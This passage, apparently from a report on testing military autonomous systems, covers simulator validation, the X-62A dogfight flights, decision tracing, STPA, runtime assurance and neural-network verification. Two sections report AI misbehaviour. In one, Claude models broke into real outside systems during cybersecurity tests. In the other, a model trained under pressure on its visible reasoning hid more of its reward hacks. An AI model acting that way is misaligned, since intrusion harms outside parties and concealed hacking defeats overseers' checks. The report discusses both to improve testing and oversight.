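| Haze | 84% | 22 of 40 (55%) | 40% to 69% |

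The simulator fails in haze. Even if the true live rate were 69%, the top of the interval, the simulated rate would be 15 points too high.

The simulator appears to match the clear-weather result, but 40 flights are too few to establish this. The true rate could be as low as 77%, which would make the simulator wrong by 14 points. If the team found the lorry on 90 of 100 flights, the interval would narrow to about 83% to 94%, and the simulator would meet the 10-point limit. When the sample is small, a statistical test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of agreement. For example, if the team had made only five flights in haze and found the lorry on three, the result would have been consistent with the simulator's 84%.

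Very large samples can make differences statistically significant even when they are too small to matter. After about 3,500 live flights in clear weather, for example, a one-point difference would be significant but have no practical importance to the army. The Department of Defense therefore tells programmes to decide what size of difference matters, and to ask people who know the system what the measured differences mean.

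Averaging over weather would have hidden the failure. If one flight in ten at the test site is hazy, the simulator's overall rate is less than 4 points too high, well inside the limit. An army that relied on that average and sent the aircraft to a hazy coast would expect a much higher rate than it would get.

Simulated and live results can also have the same average but different spreads. Suppose the detector first recognises a lorry at an average of 1,200 metres in both simulated and live flights. The standard deviation is 100 metres in the simulator and 300 in the air, and both sets of distances follow a bell curve. To save fuel, the engineers propose to space the search lines so that the aircraft comes within 900 metres of every lorry. The detector would need a closer approach for about one lorry in 740 based on the simulated flights, but for about one in six based on the live flights.

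Comparing averages would miss this, so the Department of Defense recommends comparing variances and whole distributions too. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method, plots a curve for each set of results showing the share that falls below each distance, then measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Here the gap is about 24 percentage points. With 40 live flights and 10,000 simulated ones, chance alone would produce a gap above about 22 points only 5% of the time.

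The engineers might find that their simulator draws haze as uniform, while real haze is thickest near the ground. They can adjust the model until it gives 55%, but the 40 flights they used to adjust it can't serve as an independent check. They need new flights for that, preferably in a different place. Until then, the team should limit its claim to clear weather, the kinds of lorry it used and the range of sun heights it flew in.

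Some simulated conditions cannot be checked against real flights. For example, nobody can fly against an enemy jammer that intelligence agencies know only from rumours. The Department of Defense separates statistical uncertainty, which more trials reduce, from knowledge uncertainty, which only new information reduces. Running the simulated jammer a million times would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but it would not show whether the simulation matches the real jammer.

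Officials accredit a simulator for a specific purpose. Approval to estimate detection rates in clear weather is not evidence that the simulator can predict fuel consumption. For operational testing, the Pentagon requires a new accreditation for each new use, though earlier work can shorten the process.

### The X-62A

The best-known stand-in vehicle for learned autonomy is the US Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter with software that can make it handle like other aircraft. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which used dogfights, or close-range air combat, as a hard problem for developing autonomy that pilots would trust. A year later, one of the programme's learned agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

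DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft next, but it went straight to the X-62A and saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme on longer-range combat. The real aircraft flew against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

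DARPA reported no major problems in the first ACE flights but some differences from the simulations. Shield AI, one of the four organisations that supplied agents, later described one such difference in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots noticed that the agent approached its opponent too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers built this into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved in the next tests. The agent had presumably learned an approach that scored well in simulation, so more simulated dogfights with the same scoring would probably have reinforced it.

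By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 flights for ACE, and the team was ready to fly it against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

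Human pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, ready to disconnect the agent. A separate safety system from the 1990s monitored more than 200 limits and could hand control to the pilots automatically. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test had therefore been rated low risk, no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. The pilots never used their safety switch during the dogfights.

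The team tested whether the agents obeyed rules on collision avoidance, flight limits, combat training and clear lines of fire, and studied pilots' trust in them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that the Department of Defense had not disclosed who won the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said of DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed fighters that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He gave no scores, and it is unclear whether he meant these flights.

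Across the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the flights don't show how reliable any one agent is. Even if a single version had flown all 21 without a failure, that would have ruled out only failure rates above about 13% per flight. The flights are much better evidence that a team can test learned agents safely when a mature safety system and a pilot are on board. An uncrewed fighter has no pilot on board, so its developers can't assume their tests would be as safe.

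The X-62A dogfights also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) listed real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the omissions. An agent could therefore manoeuvre well without having to find its opponent through cloud or jamming.

### What followed the dogfights

DARPA says the combat flights continued in 2024. That September, the X-62A was also used to test a safety filter in flight with a human at the controls, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that all 14 test points were completed. The Air Force then began to fill the gap in sensors. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) described plans to add radar and other equipment that would allow more complex scenarios.

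In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported 27 intercepts over eight flights. Repeated intercepts with a real sensor are stronger evidence than a single demonstration, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. In a parallel programme that month, engineers installed an agent from an outside supplier (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The radar is due in the next phase.

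Because there is only one X-62A, the Air Force has also modified a group of standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM. The work closely followed the usual progression. Engineers began simulated combat in 2024, first one against one and later two against two, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. Months of ground tests followed. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, from the Air Force's equipment command (AFMC), dates the first check flights to June 2026 and the first flights under an agent's control to July. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

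VENOM can provide more flights on aircraft more like those in service, but it can't yet show how the agents would perform in war. James Valpiani, the general managing the next stage of the research, told DARPA (2026) that many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

Kendall said that ACE's success had contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed fighters that flew to Florida in December 2026. The X-62A flights support that decision well because they are evidence that learned agents can control a fast jet. But the new aircraft have different airframes, sensors and software, so testers still have to measure how those parts work together.

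### From simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues applied the same progression to a spacecraft and published more of the comparison between stages. They describe a "trust gap" in which operators won't trust a system without more testing, but won't allow much testing until they trust it. The problem is worse for satellites because engineers can't bring them down for repairs.

One case study tested a neural network that steered a small satellite, about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before launch, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor in the loop, and eight that also included the control hardware.

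The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the steering commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. A few tests can find systematic faults like these because they recur, but eight hardware tests could easily miss a rare fault.

In orbit, the satellite kept the sensor away from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds it could no longer do this while pointing in the chosen direction, so it turned away from that direction to protect the sensor, as its designers intended. After the flight, the team reran each ground test from the satellite's actual starting position, and the results closely matched the flight. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns, so the simulators are least trustworthy for those periods.

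Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. Their data support this for one network on one kind of task, when the engineers know the starting conditions. Engineers usually don't know these precisely before a flight, and the researchers say that ground tests are mainly useful for predicting trends and limits. The task was also unusually easy to simulate, because the equations for a rotating satellite are well known and the network did not have to interpret images. Because its network did no sensing, the team skipped the stage in which robots carry real sensors through mock manoeuvres. That stage would be one of the most useful for the search aircraft, whose simulator misrepresented how haze looks to the camera.

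### The test environment as a hazard

Simulated trials are safe only if the system's actions stay inside the simulation. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude AI models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

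Testers need barriers that isolate a system whether or not it treats the test as a simulation, because telling it that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. They also need to check those barriers before each run by trying to send something out. The barriers and checks matter more as simulations become more realistic, because when simulated networks, maps and messages look exactly like real ones, a real one is hard for the system or a tired engineer to detect.

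The search aircraft would pose this problem on its first mixed test. Suppose a computer inserts a simulated lorry into the live camera picture, and the aircraft descends for a closer look. The simulator's map may not include the real power line above the field. The software that keeps the aircraft clear of obstacles must therefore use real measurements, even while the detector is processing simulated lorries. The engineers also need to label every simulated report and keep it off the army's operational network, so that a commander doesn't send soldiers to look for a simulated lorry.

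## Finding out how the system reaches its decisions

Simulated and live flights show what the search aircraft did, but not why. Without knowing why, a team can't tell which results will be the same in a new place.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical driverless vehicle that brakes for a shade of red rather than for stop signs. It could pass a thousand tests at ordinary junctions, but the thousandth would add almost nothing to the first, because every sign would be both red and octagonal. Two simple trials, one with a stop sign painted grey and one with a red awning, would show whether the vehicle was responding to the colour or the sign. But testers would think of these trials only if they already suspected that the colour mattered.

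*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives a more dangerous example. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, so a car that trains there may learn to look for the rise. It will seem to detect the road's edge perfectly until it reaches a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise, and drives off. The testers would have misunderstood from the start how the car detected the edge, since its method would not have changed at the cliff.

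This is a problem for designed experiments, because testers who vary haze and sun height assume that these factors, rather than something that happens to accompany them, cause the results. Suppose the testers drove the lorry to its hiding place before each of the 80 flights in haze and sunlight, and the detector had learned to look for fresh tyre tracks. It might miss almost every lorry that had been parked since before the last rain. The 95% intervals around the detection rates would not reflect this, because they account only for chance.

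Porter and colleagues want testers to work out how a system decides, use that understanding to predict its behaviour, and then look for cases where the predictions fail. A surprising success should worry testers as much as a surprising failure, because both show that they have misunderstood the system. Predictable poor performance is easier to manage, since a commander who knows that an aircraft performs badly in haze can keep it on the ground. Understanding how a system decides also reduces the number of tests needed. For example, testers do not need a large trial to learn that a simple pressure mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, because they know that it responds only to weight.

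### Tracing one wrong report

In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues proposed dividing a decision into stages and examining each separately. In perception, the system turns signals from its sensors into objects, such as a lorry 400 metres to the north. It stores these in a world model, a database that also records the system's own condition. In reasoning, it works out what is likely to happen and what it could do. In selection, it picks one of those options. The stages are not always clearly separate, particularly in systems that use one large neural network for everything.

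Suppose the search aircraft reports a lorry beside a barn at 10:20, and soldiers sent to look find only a hay trailer. The testers go through the aircraft's records. At 10:02 the detector correctly identified a lorry there, which drove away six minutes later. At 10:15 the aircraft passed again, and the detector correctly labelled the trailer. But the software that maintains the world model treats two sightings within 50 metres of each other as the same object, and keeps whichever label has the higher score. The lorry label scored higher, so the world model still contained a lorry. The planner rejected the option of taking another look because the score was high, and sent the report.

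The records show that the detector and the planner both worked correctly, so the engineers need to change the rule for merging sightings. If they had seen only the wrong report, they would probably have blamed the detector and retrained it on more pictures of trailers. That would have left the fault in place and might have changed how the detector responds to other pictures.

| What the records show | Where the fault is | Repair |
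|---|---|---|
| The camera picture is blurred | Sensor | Refocus or replace the camera |
| The picture is sharp, but the detector labels the trailer a lorry | Perception | Retrain the detector or change its design |
| The detector is right, but the world model still contains a lorry | World model | Change how the software merges sightings |
| The world model marks the object as doubtful, but the planner never considers a second look | Options | Correct whatever ruled it out, such as a wrong fuel estimate |
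| The planner considers a second look and rejects it | Choice | Increase the penalty for a false report |

Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. An incorrect model contradicts the facts, as the aircraft's did at 10:15, while an incomplete model may contain only true statements but lack information needed for a good decision. Their example is a car that measures the grip of its wheels but has no information about temperature, and so brakes badly on ice. If the search aircraft's world model did not store the time of each sighting, no merging rule could take time into account until the engineers added it to the model. Supplying missing information may even require a new sensor, so testers need to find such gaps early.

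Once engineers have traced a fault to perception, they still need to find out whether the detector's design or its training data caused it. A program that learned about cats from pictures of house cats and tigers may fail to recognise a cougar, even though its code and design are sound. The cause is harder to find when the object is rare. If engineers have only 30 pictures of lorries under nets, they may use each one many times to balance the training set. The pictures they hold back for checking then look much like the ones they trained on, so a detector that has memorised those 30 scenes can still score well.

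Some faults can be reduced only by making performance worse elsewhere, and some may not be fixable at all. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a radar that detects movement. Fast vehicles stand out clearly from the ground, so engineers should be able to fix a radar that misses them. Slow vehicles look much like bushes in the wind, so a stricter threshold reduces false alarms only by missing more vehicles. Parked vehicles may be indistinguishable from some backgrounds, whatever the design. The last row of the table involves a similar trade-off. A higher penalty for false reports would make the search aircraft take more second looks and cover less ground, so the army has to decide how much coverage it is willing to lose.

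### Recording decisions from the inside

Nobody could trace the report about the hay trailer without records of what happened inside the software. The Department of Defense uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for the equipment and programs that make such records. On the search aircraft, this instrumentation would record the camera pictures, the detector's labels and scores, every change to the world model, and the options the planner considered and their scores. Each entry needs an accurate timestamp so that testers can match it with the others.

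Testers then compare these records with ground truth, meaning what was really there. A simulator provides ground truth automatically. On a test range, the team can put a satellite tracker on each lorry and survey the barns and trailers. Testers have to do some translation to make the comparison, because a machine's world model may look nothing like a person's map. Some differences are harmless, such as the wrong colour for a trailer when no later step uses the colour.

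Such records can help explain why a system failed a test. In the army's 40 searches, the unit missed the lorry 12 times. Suppose the records show that on five of those flights the aircraft never came close enough to see it, on four the detector gave a clear picture of it too low a score, on two the world model merged it with a tractor, and on one the report was lost with the radio link. A perfect detector would then have found the lorry in at most four more searches, raising the detection rate from 70% to 80%. The planner's choice of route caused more misses than the detector did, which supervisors could not have learned from the detection rate alone.

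Records can also help clarify ambiguous results. Porter and colleagues describe a test in which American F-35s stand in for enemy fighters. If an autonomous fighter ignores them, it may have failed to detect them, or it may have correctly recognised them as friendly.

Porter and colleagues argue that the machine has to make these records itself. People taking notes by hand could not keep up, and two situations that a person would describe in the same words may give the software quite different inputs.

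Recording takes a lot of storage. If the search aircraft takes two pictures a second, at five megabytes each, a three-hour flight produces 108 gigabytes, and 300 flights produce about 32 terabytes. The team could save space by keeping only the pictures around each report, but it would then lose those of lorries the detector missed, since they produced no report. Porter and colleagues suggest recording nearly everything early in testing, then recording less once testers know which data matter. The recorder also needs space, power and processor time on the aircraft, and a heavy load could delay the decisions it is recording. An enemy could read the records to work out how the system behaves, or alter them to corrupt later training or testing.

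Engineers may learn little about how a neural network reaches its decisions, even from complete records. They can store the thousands of numbers that pass between its layers, but most have no obvious meaning. One remedy is to build the system from modules that exchange information people can read. Testers can then feed made-up inputs to each module, then to longer and longer chains of modules, because modules that work on their own may fail when combined.

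Testers can look for the parts of an input that affect a single module's output. For example, they can cover one patch of a picture at a time and see how the detector's score changes. If covering the lorry lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.85, and covering the tyre tracks lowers it to 0.30, the detector is mainly using the tracks. Porter and colleagues warned in 2020 that more ambitious methods, which link features of a scene to parts of a network, took a lot of labour and had mixed success. In 2025 the Department of Defense still cautioned that instrumentation may not be enough to make an AI component understandable.

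### Inferring decisions from the outside

Some development programmes have refused to explain how their systems make decisions, or to let testers instrument them, in order to protect their algorithms. Porter and colleagues, who had dealt with such programmes, recommend that the Pentagon obtain rights to the decision software and its data. This may be difficult with commercial products, because their makers have other customers.

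In *A Software Tool for Evaluating Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Homaifar, Karimoddini and colleagues (2021) present the Data-Driven Intelligent Prediction Tool (DIPT), which infers what a drone is doing, and what it has probably detected, from information available outside its decision software. They tested it on simulated drones that use cameras to search together for a target on the ground and request confirmation from one another when they find something.

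One part of DIPT infers the drone's current mode, such as flying a search pattern or surveying a possible target, from its position, heading, rate of turn and speed. For example, a switch from flying parallel lines to circling might indicate a change of mode. A learning program produces the if-then rules for this part by keeping and recombining those that predict best. The other part estimates how well the drone can perceive the target. It combines experts' rules about conditions such as light, visibility and the camera's field of view, and allows for disagreement between the experts. DIPT also compares the drone's calculated target position with the true position in the simulator. A tester can watch all this during the simulated flight or replay it later.

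Homaifar and colleagues report that the first part reached the accuracy they wanted with about 9,000 training examples, and that the second classified the drones' perception "very well". They give no accuracy figure for either, so testers can't tell how often the inferences will be wrong.

The test was also easier than the job DIPT is meant to do. Homaifar and colleagues chose these drones because they could check the tool's answers against the drones' actual logic, and they trained the tool partly on rules published by the drones' developer. A company that keeps its code secret may well keep its rules secret too. The results are evidence that software can recognise known modes from a simulated flight path, but not that it can discover modes that weren't specified in advance.

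Observation from outside also has a more basic limit, which is that different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. One of these drones may leave its search pattern because it has finished the search, run out of time, run low on battery or received an order to abort, and the change in its flight may look the same each time. Homaifar and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to distinguish a finished search from one that had run out of time. To tell two such causes apart, testers need a situation, like the grey stop sign, in which they would produce different behaviour.

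### The system's own explanation

Some systems can explain their decisions in words. AI agents based on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a future search aircraft might add to its report that it recognised the lorry by its cab and rear axle. This explanation is a different kind of evidence from a record of the detector's score, which the software used in making its decision. The explanation is a further output, and the process that produced it may have little to do with how the system identified the lorry.

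Testers can check an explanation of a decision by changing the cause it names. Suppose an aircraft's software reports a lorry, and the explanation cites the cab and axle. Testers can edit both out of the picture and run the software again. If it still reports a lorry, those features were not necessary for the report. If the report disappears when testers remove only the tyre tracks, the explanation left out something important.

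Training can make explanations less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The problem under study was reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

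If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have seen a modest improvement, even though the total had risen.

Google also did a similar run in which the training had no visible reasoning to act on, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training pressure on the visible reasoning caused the drop in mentions. We can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be in other models, but its direction is a serious warning. Cheng adds that some models are much better than others at controlling what they write in their visible reasoning. On one test of this ability, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current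 in October 2026.

The search aircraft's engineers could make the same mistake if they penalised explanations that mentioned tyre tracks. The aircraft might learn to leave the tracks out of its explanations while still relying on them. The engineers would do better to train the detector on lorries without tyre tracks and leave the explanations alone.

Explanations are still useful as leads, even though a fluent one may persuade a supervisor to accept a wrong report. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, and each mention gave the researchers something specific to investigate. When the aircraft's explanation mentions tracks, the testers can fly 20 searches with fresh tracks and 20 without, in random order. If it finds the lorry on 18 of the searches with tracks and 9 of those without, the flights are the evidence that tracks matter, but the team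 might never have thought to make them without the explanation.

An explanation that mentions no shortcut deserves much less weight. A team that investigated only suspicious explanations would have missed more than a third of the hacks at the end of Google's run. The testers should also pick some reports at random, including correct ones with sensible explanations, and check whether the aircraft still makes those reports when the stated reason is absent.

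## Proving limits in advance and enforcing them during operation

Even a team that understands how the search aircraft makes decisions can't test it in every valley and every kind of weather. But the team can decide what the aircraft must never do, then try to prove mathematically that the aircraft will stay within those limits, or add a device that intervenes when it is about to break one.

### From a loss to a constraint

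The Department of Defense recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for working out what to forbid. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas describe its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018).

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the search aircraft, one loss is a crash, and the hazard is flying within 100 metres of the ground. The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each order and what information comes back. The supervisor sets the boundary, the planner chooses headings and heights, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces.

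In the third step, they ask how each order could be unsafe. STPA lists four possibilities, shown here for the planner's orders to climb or descend.

| How an order can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The ground rises, and the planner orders no climb |
| It should not have been given | The planner orders a descent through cloud that hides a ridge |
| It comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The planner orders a climb when the aircraft is too close to clear the ridge |
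| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The climb ends below a safe height |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. The map may be out of date, or the supervisor may think the planner has control while the planner waits for the supervisor. In the second case every part could be working as designed, so searching for broken parts would miss the problem. The analysis produces constraints on what the system may do. For example, a simple program can check the rule that "the aircraft may descend only while it can still clear the highest ground within reach by 100 metres".

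The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. For example, the protection against exceeding flight limits was inadequate, and the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human might itself have been unsafe.

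The issues STPA found are good evidence that the mandatory processes had missed a lot. They are weaker evidence for STPA itself, because a fresh team using another method might have found many of the same issues. STPA's results also depend heavily on the analysts' skill, and the method does not produce probabilities.

### A backup that takes over

Runtime assurance enforces constraints while the system is operating. It works as follows:

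1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a new heading.
2. A monitor calculates whether the system could still recover if it carried out the proposal.
3. A switching rule lets the proposal through if the answer is yes, with some margin to spare. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.
4. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking or climbing, until the switching rule judges it safe to hand control back.

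The Department of Defense calls this combination of monitor, switching rule and backup a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy. The X-62A's safety system did the same job, with human pilots as the backup. Engineers can retrain the learned controller every week without weakening the argument that the system will stay within the limit, provided that the argument rests only on those three parts.

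The switching rule has to act early enough. Suppose a driverless ground vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 metres a second. Its brakes respond after half a second, then slow it by 4 metres a second every second. The distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The backup must therefore act at least 60 metres from the obstacle. At 10 metres a second, 17.5 metres would be enough, so a fixed 60-metre rule would stop the vehicle needlessly whenever it drove slowly through a gate. The 60-metre figure assumes good grip. If wet grass halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 110 metres to stop, and if the backup takes over at 60, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres a second.

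The search aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to turn it. At 50 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, an aircraft heading straight for the edge of its area needs about 440 metres to turn away, plus 25 for a half-second delay. A tailwind of 10 metres a second raises the total from 465 metres to about 620, not counting the time needed to roll into the bank. Fuel, height and other aircraft add limits. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a boundary with so many dimensions and check it in real time.

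### Slowing down before the limit

A sudden switch to the backup can interrupt a task that needed only a small correction. A barrier condition allows gentler corrections. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the system's state x, which includes quantities such as position and speed. The function is positive when the system is inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. To keep h(x) ≥ 0, they allow only actions that satisfy

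dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. In words, the system may approach the limit only at a rate proportional to the margin it has left, and once it reaches the limit it may not go any further. If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative. The fastest it can shrink is h(0) × e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without crossing it.

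Suppose the ground vehicle must stay at least 10 metres from obstacles, so h is its distance minus 10, and α is 0.2 per second. If we ignore the delay in the brakes, its highest permitted speeds towards an obstacle are as follows.

| Distance from obstacle | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 110 metres | 20 metres a second |
| 60 metres | 10 metres a second |
| 20 metres | 2 metres a second |
| 10 metres | 0 |

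A filter passes any command that meets the condition and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. The learned controller keeps steering, and the vehicle slows down.

With α at 0.2, the vehicle never has to brake harder than its maximum of 4 metres per second squared. With α at 0.5, it could stay at full speed until it was 50 metres away, but would then need two and a half times its maximum braking. The guarantee therefore holds only if the vehicle always has a permitted action that it can physically carry out. It also requires accurate distance measurements and a correct model of how the vehicle moves.

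### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft provide field evidence that an automatic backup can work. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects against the mistakes of human pilots, whose decisions, like those of a learning system, can't be fully tested. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant. Air Combat Command specifies that it should activate only when necessary. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have reason to switch off a system that took the controls on every low pass.

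Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service, pilots flew F-16s into the ground while the aircraft were under control. DefenceTalk quotes a count of 34 such crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot had passed out. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* adds that the pilot was a trainee from an allied country and that high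 acceleration had caused the blackout.

Each save is fairly convincing by itself. The system waits until the last moment, so most of these aircraft would probably have crashed without it, and an unconscious pilot had no chance of pulling up. But these counts include only successes. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm that. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts would rule out only success rates below about 78%. To estimate the rate properly, we would need to know how many crashes the system failed to prevent. To judge its drawbacks fairly, we would also need to know how often it took control unnecessarily.

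Air forces keep buying the system. It has been on the F-35 since 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and Israel will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). However, it protects only against collisions with the ground. Its terrain map does not contain other aircraft, so the developers built a separate system to prevent collisions in the air.

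### What a proof about a network covers

Runtime assurance stops a bad action just before it happens, while formal verification can sometimes prove in advance that a component will never propose one. To verify a neural network, engineers give a program called a verifier the network with its settings fixed, a set of inputs, and a claim about the outputs. The verifier then tries to prove the claim for every input in the set or find an input that violates it.

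A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first calculates a range for each part. Neither difference can exceed 1, so y can't exceed 2. That limit is too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which testing inputs one at a time could never do.

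Each "max" in a network is a switch that can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid nearly all of this work by first calculating tight ranges, which often show that a switch can be in only one position.

The classic test problem is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set by training), five inputs describing the encounter and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. In 2017, researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 cases to verify.

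*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check, or six hours for the whole set. MathWorks has published a software tutorial on running them, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. A retrained network needs a new proof, but a computer can attempt one overnight for networks of this size.

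The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The best verifier settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. One of the two had written an earlier verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a best total of 2,575 for 2025, but that year's problems were different, so the higher 2026 total does not measure progress.

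The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But a network's size alone is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is. Some of the problems for the largest network concerned changes to a single pixel, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole classes of encounter.

### Proofs about cameras

The search aircraft's detector is harder to verify than ACAS Xu because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a lorry. Verifiers usually start from one picture and prove that small changes to it will not change the detector's answer. These changes can be very small. In one set of problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, the camera turns by up to 0.00025 degrees or moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre, which the search aircraft travels in a fifth of a microsecond.

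Another common claim is that the label will stay the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 steps out of 255. This covers a little camera noise, but not a camouflage net or a new viewing angle. Even this limited claim is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues report results on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, using networks that developers had trained to make such proofs easier.

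| Permitted change in brightness | Correct on original pictures | Provably correct on all permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps in 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps in 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

In the first row, the verifier timed out on another 6.6% of the pictures, so the share that withstands the changes may be as high as about 73%. The second network was trained to withstand larger changes, but it was wrong on many more of the original pictures. An army would have to decide whether a proof that the network withstands noise is worth missing more lorries in good conditions.

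Researchers can cover a wider range of pictures by adding a second network that generates them. Kaulen and colleagues describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The generator produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values representing changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then cover every image the generator can produce from a chosen range of these numbers. The proof doesn't cover images the generator can't produce, such as one with a fuel lorry parked across the taxiway.

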